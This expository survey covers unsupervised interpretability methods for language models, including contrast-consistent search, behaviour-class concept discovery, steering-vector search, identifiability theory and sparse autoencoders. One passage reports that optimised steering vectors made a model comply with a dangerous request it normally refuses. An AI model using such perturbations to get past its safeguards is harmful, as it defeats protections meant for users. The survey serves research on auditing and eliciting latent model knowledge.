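In contrast-consistent search (CCS), the investigator writes pairs of statements without knowing which member of each pair is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it for questions that people can't answer reliably, where truth labels would be missing or wrong. It has three steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$).
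2. Record the activation at the last token of each. Subtract the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from every "No" activation, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two sets.
3. Train a linear probe $p$, whose output is the probability that a statement is true, to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

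The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the other term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Some examples show how the two work together:

- Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.
- Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.
- Probabilities of 0 and 0 give 1 + 0 = 1.

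To answer a question, the probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and says "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. In one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The probe was therefore not just reading off what the model was about to say. (Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have disturbed it more than the falsehoods did.)

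CCS is trained without truth labels, but its evaluation used them twice. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in each dataset, which requires knowing them. The loss also doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so they reported whichever reading was more accurate on the test set. They do outline a way to settle this without labels. Sharkey and colleagues add that CCS still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

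### Why the loss does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy them perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property, say that it mentions an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Its loss is

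$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = [h - h]^2 + 0 = 0,$$

because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of $h$ and $1 - (1 - h)$, which is $h$. It therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by answering "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

Imperfect probes have the same problem. Swapping $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ reverses the answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. One could therefore start from any probe and swap the two values for selected questions to produce any pattern of answers at the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly modified loss.

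These proofs show only that such probes exist as functions, and leave open whether a linear probe can express them or training will find them. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on one task often worked on quite different ones, which suggests that something related to truth is easy to find in ordinary datasets. Experiments are needed to test whether it remains easy to find when another property competes with it.

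### When another property is more prominent

Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The first principal component of the pair differences usually did the same. Logistic regression with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

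This is puzzling at first, because both members of a pair end with the same random word, so subtracting one from the other should remove it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation, which comes down to the following. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the prompt says "positive" and $-1$ if it says "negative", $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the review's real sentiment, and $r$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". Suppose the activation is

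$$a = s\,u + r\,b + sy\,t + sr\,w.$$

Here $u$ represents the answer word, $b$ the random word, and $t$ truth, since $sy = +1$ exactly when the statement is true. The vector $w$ represents the combination of answer word and random word. Subtracting the mean for each answer word removes $s\,u$, and the difference within each pair is then

$$2y\,t + 2r\,w.$$

The random word's own direction $b$ is gone, but the combination remains. If $t$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the first principal component points along the longer one, whether or not that is $t$.

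Adding a random opinion from a fictional expert called Alice to the prompt had the same effect. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than track Alice's beliefs.

Laurito and colleagues tested a fix that also follows from the formula. Averaging the two members of a pair cancels every term containing $s$ and leaves only $r\,b$. Clustering these averages therefore groups the pairs by random word, independently of truth. Within each cluster $r$ is constant, so subtracting the mean for each answer word also removes $sr\,w$. The table shows accuracy on sentiment for Mistral 7B.

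| Distraction | Method | Usual means | Means per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression trained with labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair closes only part of the gap with supervised probes. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral 7B, Alice's opinion made most CCS probes inaccurate, but few of them predicted her opinion instead.

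A model can also represent what somebody else would believe, and clustering did not solve this problem. Introducing the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith raised the accuracy of CCS from about 66% to 76%, with or without clustering, although the facts were the same. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist whatever the method, because a character's beliefs can satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own. They also doubt Burns's suggestion that there may be few enough truth-like features to check one by one, since representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

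The difficulty persists in more recent models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the prompts asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers corresponded more closely to the statements' political leaning than to their accuracy.

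Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. If every answer is "yes", then $y = +1$ throughout, and subtracting the mean for each answer word removes $t$ completely. CCS and principal components did get worse when all the training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, not when all were incorrect, although the same argument applies there. When the task was to spot malicious commands after training on almost entirely safe ones, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. This was a probe trained with labels on an easier task, judging statements that one number is larger than another. It reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

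A concept can also be too obscure for these methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To show the method's limits, the paper invents a preference for poems that mention the sun and asks the model which of two poems is better. The method does no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A handful of labelled pairs could easily have conveyed the preference.

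### Sorting outputs into behaviours

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for investigators who can name a behaviour but not its cause. The investigator sorts the model's responses into classes, either by judgement or by clustering its next-token probabilities. The method then looks for the concepts that would have to change to move a prompt from one class to another.

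In their main example, a model predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually predicts yes for well-paid jobs and no for badly paid ones, and for jobs in between it predicts yes more often for men than for women. That gives four classes of behaviour: people in well-paid jobs, men in mid-paid jobs, women in mid-paid jobs, and people in badly paid jobs. Occupation and gender explain all four classes, but the method isn't given this information.

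A network $\tau$ compresses each activation into a few numbers $\hat z$, in this case two. Training has two parts:

- **Prediction.** A linear classifier has to predict the behaviour class from $\hat z$. This discards information that doesn't affect the behaviour.
- **Contrast.** For each pair of classes $k$ and $l$, the method guesses a shift $\hat\delta_{kl}$ with only one nonzero entry and minimises

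$$\min_{i,j}\, \lVert \hat z_{l,j} - \hat z_{k,i} - \hat\delta_{kl} \rVert^2,$$

where $i$ runs over examples in class $k$ and $j$ over examples in class $l$.

The contrast term expresses the sparsity assumption. For each concept, some pair of classes must differ in that concept alone. This means that changing the concept can move some prompt from one class to the other, but changing any other single concept can't. Middling men and middling women are such a pair for gender.

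Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the true concepts $z$ up to order and scale. If the classes depend on the concepts through a linear classifier, accurate prediction ensures that the learned numbers satisfy $\hat z = Az + c$ for some matrix $A$ and constant $c$, so the concepts may still be mixed together. For example, if $A$ were a rotation by 45 degrees, a change in gender alone, $(1,0)$, would become $(0.71, 0.71)$, which the contrast term rules out because it has two nonzero entries. Applying the same reasoning to every concept leaves each column of $A$ with a single nonzero entry, so each learned number matches one concept.

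However, the proof assumes something the loss doesn't enforce: that changing any single learned number other than the chosen one cannot move a prompt between the two classes. One fitting pair of examples is enough to satisfy the loss, and when concepts vary continuously, such a pair can often be found for a rotated solution too.

The experiments were still encouraging. Goyal and colleagues used real biographies and activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but simulated the behaviour so that they knew which concepts caused it. The method scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far each learned number depends on only one concept. Prediction without the contrast term scored 0.05, even though its two numbers contained most of the information. Two sparse autoencoder latents scored 0.49 at the best layer when chosen for how well they predicted the behaviour classes, and 0.76 when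 chosen using the known concepts. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is uneven because they were not trained to predict those classes.

They then studied refusals, using 1,500 prompts that were harmful, harmless or only sounded harmful. They sorted the prompts into three classes by how likely the model was to refuse, without telling the method which of the three kinds each prompt was. They plotted the two learned numbers and interpreted one as harmfulness and the other as topic. There are no known causes to check this interpretation against, and they acknowledge that the sparsity assumption can't be verified here.

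Sorting outputs into behaviours is a form of labelling, but the labels describe what the model did, not why. This saves work for an investigator who knows the behaviour and wants to find its cause. However, the method can only find concepts that affect the chosen behaviour, so studying refusals won't reveal what drives flattery.

In the biography experiment, the behaviour labels gave much of the same information as concept labels. Two of the four classes differ only in gender, so an ordinary probe trained to separate them would be a gender probe. Goyal and colleagues also chose the network's size using scores computed from the true concepts, then reused those settings for refusals. A harder test would use a behaviour whose causes were wholly unknown, with settings chosen without help from a similar solved problem.

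### Searching for perturbations with large effects

An investigator can also leave the behaviours open and see what the model can be made to do. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjust it until it changes a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt and their default settings, this amounts to

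$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\; \sum_t \big\lVert h_t(\theta) - h_t(0) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t(\theta)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$ when $\theta$ is added, and $R$ is a fixed length. The objective doesn't mention any concept or behaviour.

If $R$ is tiny, the layers in between act almost like a matrix, and the best $\theta$ is the direction that this matrix stretches most. But tiny perturbations barely affect the text, and large ones produce gibberish. Mack and Turner usually found an intermediate length at which the model wrote fluent but different text. At that length there are many local maxima, so different random starting points lead to different vectors.

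They argue that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one that later layers use. Adding random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the model's usual response, which supports this. With only one arithmetic prompt, the method found a vector that made a small Qwen model reason step by step, raising its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

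Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a larger Qwen model, using one dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. They discuss two that made the model comply and two that made it treat the request as part of a fantasy game. A person has to read the model's outputs both to find such vectors and to choose a suitable $R$. The method uncovered hidden behaviours that had been trained into a small model on an arithmetic task, but failed on subtler ones.

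As with other steering results, a large effect doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary text. Mack and Turner see this as an advantage, because an auditor may want to know how a model could behave in situations the available data don't cover.

In a follow-up, another researcher searched for changes in the output instead of a later layer. The researcher trained 20 sets of adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, on Qwen1.5-14B. The training objective rewarded predictions that differed from the original model's, and a second term kept the predictions confident so that the text stayed coherent. For each set, the researcher subtracted the mean activation without the adapters from the mean activation with them. This is the difference in means again, but optimisation creates the contrast, so nobody has to write two groups of prompts.

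The researcher tested whether each vector reproduced its adapters' behaviour by having a language model describe how the vector and the adapters each changed the responses to 96 new prompts, then measuring how similar the descriptions were. The similarity scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the researcher counted the top five vectors as successes. Three of these each had one clear effect, making the model ask follow-up questions, preach or show empathy. Another added a third character to conversations but produced alliterative, poetic text when subtracted, so it probably mixed two features. The fifth made the model mention more often that it was an AI.

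Five out of 20 is hard to judge because the researcher made no comparison with descriptions of unrelated vectors. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but the corresponding vector did not, so some behaviours may require more than adding a single direction. The prompts may also have influenced the findings, because the researcher chose scenes, such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m., to draw out unguarded responses.

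### Style axes from many responses to one prompt

A model's responses to the same prompt vary if it picks its tokens at random. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, use this variation to find the ways in which a model's style can differ for a particular prompt. Their procedure needs no training and only one prompt:

1. Generate 30 responses to the prompt.
2. Average the activations over all the tokens of each response, at the second-to-last layer.
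3. Compute the first two principal components of the 30 averages.
4. Steer the model in both directions along each component, and have a language model describe the difference between the two resulting texts in one word, such as "formality".

The goal here is to find whatever varies most, rather than a particular concept such as truth, so doing that is no longer a flaw.

To test the axes, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people which aspects of style they would like to control for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a request. The axes covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests. The most they could have covered was 51.7%, because there were only two axes per prompt and people usually asked for more. Raters also compared the steered texts with the one-word labels, and judged the labels mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of their ratings.

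The matching was generous. A label counted if a text-embedding model gave it a similarity of at least 0.65 to any request, and the language model was instructed to name a stylistic difference regardless of the input. Principal components computed from embeddings of the responses, without the model's activations, mostly reflected length and vocabulary, but their labels still matched a request 38.4% of the time. The activations clearly add something, but the 72.8% should be compared with a baseline of this size rather than with zero.

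The results also depended on the model. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the axes matched a request, apparently because layout and sentence structure varied more than style. A style that matters to people may lie along a later component in that model, or may not vary at all across 30 responses. Mallavarapu and Gu didn't control for response length or formatting in the other models, so some of those models' axes may partly reflect these features.

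In preliminary tests, directions from labelled contrasts steered the models more strongly than the discovered axes. Mallavarapu and Gu therefore suggest using the axes to learn which styles a model varies, then writing labelled prompts for the ones worth controlling. Mack and Turner recommend the same order for their steering vectors.

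## Why activations alone do not determine the features

Suppose the investigator has only activations from a large body of ordinary text, with no labels, pairs or behaviours. An algorithm can always split the activations into parts, but many different splits may fit equally well, in which case the data can't determine which parts are the model's features. Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Contrast-consistent search lacks this property because very different probes can reach the same loss. Activations in general have the same problem, even with only two features.

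### The rotation argument

Suppose two hidden factors $z = (z_1, z_2)$ produce each activation through a fixed matrix, $x = Az$, so that the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. Suppose also that the factors are independent and that each has a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Take any rotation $R$ and define

$$z' = Rz, \qquad A' = AR^{-1}.$$

Then $A'z' = AR^{-1}Rz = Az = x$, so the new factors and directions produce exactly the same activations. The new factors are just as plausible as the old ones. The density of two independent standard Gaussians,

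$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. The rotated factors are therefore independent standard Gaussians too.

For example, let $A$ be the identity matrix and $R$ a 45-degree rotation. The activation $(2,0)$ could come from one factor at 2 and the other at 0, or from two factors at 1.41 each. The activations form a round cloud with no corners, streaks or long axis, and collecting more data does not change its shape.

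Principal component analysis doesn't help, because the variance is 1 in every direction. On a finite sample it still returns components, but their directions are due to chance.

With unequal variances the answer is definite but can still be wrong. Suppose the two feature directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, which are 45 degrees apart. The covariance of the activations is then

$$AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

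and the first principal component points at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two features. The second is perpendicular to it, so neither component is a feature direction.

### Independent factors that are not Gaussian

Statisticians have long known about this problem from factor analysis. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the standard solution, which is to assume that the factors are not Gaussian.

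If each factor is uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud is now a square with sides parallel to the factor axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the coordinates dependent, because when one reaches its maximum of 1.41 at a corner of the square, the other must be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore recovers the original axes by looking for independent coordinates. If at most one factor is Gaussian, only the order, sign and scale of the factors remain undetermined.

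Two assumptions of independent component analysis (ICA) fit language models poorly. ICA assumes that features are independent, but a text that mentions Paris is more likely to be in French. Standard ICA also assumes at least as many dimensions as features, but under superposition there are more features than dimensions.

### Sparse factors

Dictionary learning assumes that only a few features are active at a time, and doesn't need the features to be independent. Suppose a two-dimensional space contains three features, and only one is active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of three lines through the origin, which are easy to see in a plot. Any other explanation that uses three directions, with one active at a time, must use the same lines.

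Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version. Let $x = Aa$, where $A$ has $m$ columns and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are nonzero. They require that

$$Aa_1 = Aa_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2 \quad \text{for all such } a_1, a_2.$$

The spark condition means that any $2k$ feature directions are linearly independent. If it holds and there are enough varied samples, any other explanation with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active features per sample is the same up to order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where recovery is approximate.

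A simpler test uses coherence, the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two feature directions. If $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, the spark condition holds. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train autoencoders with 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time, on activations with 768 dimensions. The test would require every absolute cosine to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine above 0.03, so no set of features that large can pass. The spark condition itself is weaker, and random directions almost always satisfy it.

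The number of samples is a bigger obstacle. One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees uses $k+1$ random samples for every possible set of $k$ active features, which is

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

in total. For three features with one active, that is 6 samples. For 4,096 features with 40 active, it is about $10^{98}$, and Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but this guarantee doesn't cover autoencoders of realistic size.

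### When the mixing is nonlinear

If a nonlinear function $f$ replaces the matrix, so that $x = f(z)$, knowing that the factors are independent is no longer enough to determine them, whatever their distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) show in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if $f$ can be any function.

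Height and weight show how the same data can be described by different pairs of independent factors. One pair is height and a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, and the two together determine the person's weight. An equally valid pair is weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a related result about disentanglement, the goal of having each learned variable track one real factor. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. The rotation argument explains it:

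1. Convert each factor to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles.
2. Rotate the Gaussians so that each new one mixes all the old ones.
3. Convert each result back to its original distribution.

The new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, yet each new factor depends on all the old ones. An algorithm given only $x$ cannot determine which set generated it. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data.

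An additional observed variable $u$ can distinguish the true factors from rotated ones. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) suggests using the time of each observation or the history of the series as $u$. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in one period, but variances of 4 and 1 in another. The cloud of points is round in the first period and an ellipse in the second, with its long axis along one of the factors. A 45-degree rotation leaves the round cloud unchanged but makes the coordinates of the ellipse correlated, so the rotated factors are not independent in the second period.

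Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that this works for nonlinear mixing too. Their main assumptions are:

- Different factor values always give different data, apart from noise.
- The factors are independent once $u$ is known, and their distributions belong to a standard class, the exponential family.
- $u$ takes enough values that affect the factors differently. With $n$ factors and $k$ changing parameters per factor, the proof uses $nk + 1$ values, or 21 for ten factors whose means and variances both change.

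Under some smoothness conditions, this recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. It fails if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, because the clouds move but stay round, so the data again can't distinguish the factors from a rotated version of them.

In simulations with five factors and 40 time segments, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored $u$ failed. But the proof doesn't cover discrete data, although Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that it did before they found an error. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that such guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data.

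An additional variable is easier to supply than a concept label, because the investigator does not have to know what the factors are. For text, the variable might be a token's position or the source of the document. The guarantee for causal differentiating concepts uses behaviour classes in a similar way.

### Choosing a good model without labels

Real data aren't arbitrary, so existing methods might still find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors, such as an object's shape and position, were known. They used six methods, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting.

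The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, so the same method with the same setting could produce a good model or a bad one. Someone without labels would need a way to tell them apart.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose a model's settings without labels. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also used labels on one dataset to choose settings, then compared the result with a randomly selected model. With a new random seed on the same dataset, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement was also chosen at random. Even when this procedure finds a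 good setting, it does not identify which training runs with that setting are good.

The later, extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled can depend on the measure used. These were small image models with ten learned variables each, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but choosing between runs is still a problem whenever different runs give different features.

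### What the weights and outputs add

The impossibility theorems are about recovering the factors that generated the data. Interpretability researchers want to find the variables the model uses, which may differ from those factors, and they can also examine the model's weights and outputs.

The weights can help choose between rotated explanations that fit the activations equally well. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0, z_1)$, which depends on only one of the original factors. If the factors are rotated by 45 degrees, the same neuron computes $\max(0,\, 0.71z_1' + 0.71z_2')$ and depends on both. The original axes therefore give a simpler account of what the model does. But another neuron might compute $\max(0,\, 0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2)$, and then no single pair of axes is simplest for both neurons. Using the weights also requires assuming that features are whatever makes the later computation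 simple.

The outputs alone leave even more freedom than the activations do. A language model's last step gives token $y$ a probability of

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation for text $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. For any invertible matrix $B$, replacing $f$ with $Bf$ and $g$ with $B^{-\top}g$ leaves every dot product unchanged. This allows stretching and shearing as well as rotation.

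Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show in *All or None* that if two models give the same next-token probabilities for every text, the parts of their final activations that affect those probabilities differ only by an invertible linear map. Earlier work had proved this for whole activations, assuming that the two models have the same number of dimensions and that the activations and token vectors span the whole space.

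Marconato and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all such models or in none. One is that a straight boundary separates texts for which the model would answer "yes" to a question from those for which it would answer "no". The outputs can therefore determine whether a linear probe could work, but not the angle between two directions or how to divide an activation into features.

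These results cover only the final layer and require the two models' outputs to match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a near match isn't enough. They construct a second model by rearranging the groups of activations that favour each output, along with the matching output vectors, and then lengthen the output vectors in both models. Both models then assign almost all probability to the same answers, so their output probabilities converge, but no linear map connects their activations. They also found dissimilar activations in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. In simulations, wider networks had more similar activations, so activations may differ less between large language models than in the constructed example.

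### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Most recent proofs about sparse autoencoders assume the strong linear representation hypothesis. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) also assume that the features' strengths are non-negative and mostly zero. Even under these assumptions, they find that an autoencoder can reach near-zero reconstruction loss without learning any of the true features.

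A small example shows how this can happen. Let the features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let an autoencoder have three latents, along $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each latent is active when its dot product with the activation is positive. For the activation $(1,0)$, the first two are active at 0.71 each, and adding them gives

$$0.71\,(0.71,\, 0.71) + 0.71\,(0.71,\, -0.71) \approx (1, 0).$$

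The autoencoder rebuilds $(0,1)$ equally well from the first and third latents. No latent lies along a feature, so each feature now needs two active latents instead of one. A strict enough limit on the number of active latents would rule this solution out, but researchers don't know how many features are active. Tang and colleagues propose tying some latents to directions already known. This improved recovery in their experiments, but it requires some of the prior knowledge that unsupervised methods are meant to do without.

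*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be fully recovered in the limit where they are so rare that two are almost never active together. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space can contain at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions (1,536 for 768 dimensions), so the result covers only mild superposition.

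*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures of fixed directions and meet some further conditions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's threshold to control how often the latent is active. Nobody can fully check whether a real language model's activations meet these conditions, because the true features are unknown.

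Autoencoders can also differ in their assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that common designs work best when a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest, or when every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their design. The equal-dimensions assumption fails if a model represents some concepts along a line and others, such as the days of the week, around a circle.

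Nelson and colleagues avoid assuming that true features exist. They ask whether two autoencoders trained separately on the same data will learn nearly the same directions and the same latent values, up to order and sign. They prove that this holds if reconstruction error is low and three other conditions are met:

- Latents that are active in any two observed activations have nearly perpendicular directions.
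- The strengths of active latents vary enough.
- Latents occur in enough different combinations, so that no two are always active together.

The last condition is needed because, if two features always occur together in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum.

Nelson and colleagues also redesigned the autoencoder to make it more stable. On artificial data with random feature directions, one version raised the average cosine similarity between matching directions in different runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same version scored 0.80, slightly below the standard design's 0.81.

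Stability is necessary for finding the true features, since two runs that disagree can't both be right, but it isn't sufficient. With enough data, principal component analysis of the two features 45 degrees apart gives nearly the same wrong answer every time, halfway between them.

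## Sparse autoencoders: replacing labels with sparsity

Sparse autoencoders are the usual way to apply dictionary learning to language models. Training them requires no concept labels, so people use their own concepts only afterwards, when they try to describe what the autoencoder has learned.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input, here an activation $x$ from one layer of a language model. The encoder computes a strength for each latent,

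$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, weighted by those strengths:

$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The set of directions is the dictionary. It often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over the tokens of a large body of text, of

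$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, so it penalises explanations that use many latents. The directions normally have length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

Suppose three latents have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(3,4)$. The first two latents reconstruct it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. The third reconstructs it alone with a strength of 5, at a penalty of $5\lambda$, so using the third gives a lower loss. With $\lambda = 1$, reducing its strength to 4.5 lowers the loss from 5 to 4.75, the sum of a squared error of $0.5^2$ and a penalty of 4.5. The penalty therefore also makes the strengths slightly too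 small.

The TopK variant avoids this shrinkage. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. In the example, $k = 1$ forces the autoencoder to use the third latent, but with $k = 2$ both solutions are equally good. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

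In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on small transformers and found latents that responded to, for example, DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and found, among other latents, one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Naming the latents

Training produces numbered latents without descriptions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a common procedure for describing them. They collect up to 15 of the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They then give a second copy of the model only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the latent, and ask it to predict which ones do. The score is the accuracy of these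 predictions, with chance at 50%.

A high-scoring description can still be imprecise. If a latent activates only on court citations, the description "legal text" will still score well, because few of the randomly chosen other texts are legal. The examples that activate a latent most strongly also don't show where it unexpectedly stays inactive.

### Choices that do the work of labels

Something has to pick out one dictionary from the many that would rebuild the activations. Without labels, these choices do it:

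| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Activations are sums of fixed directions |
| Sparsity | About how many features are active at once |
| Dictionary size | How many features to look for |
| Training corpus | Which features occur often enough to earn a latent |
| Encoder type | What region of activation space a feature can occupy |

The choices made in training a sparse autoencoder don't name any concepts, so it can find one that nobody proposed. But changing those choices, even the definition of a data point, changes what it finds. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe an experiment that averaged the activations over each whole turn of a conversation before training. In one conversation, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged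 one had a latent for wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model compared the two sets of latents as full descriptions of a turn, it chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. The turn-averaged latents were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% correct against 95%, since they lose the specific words.

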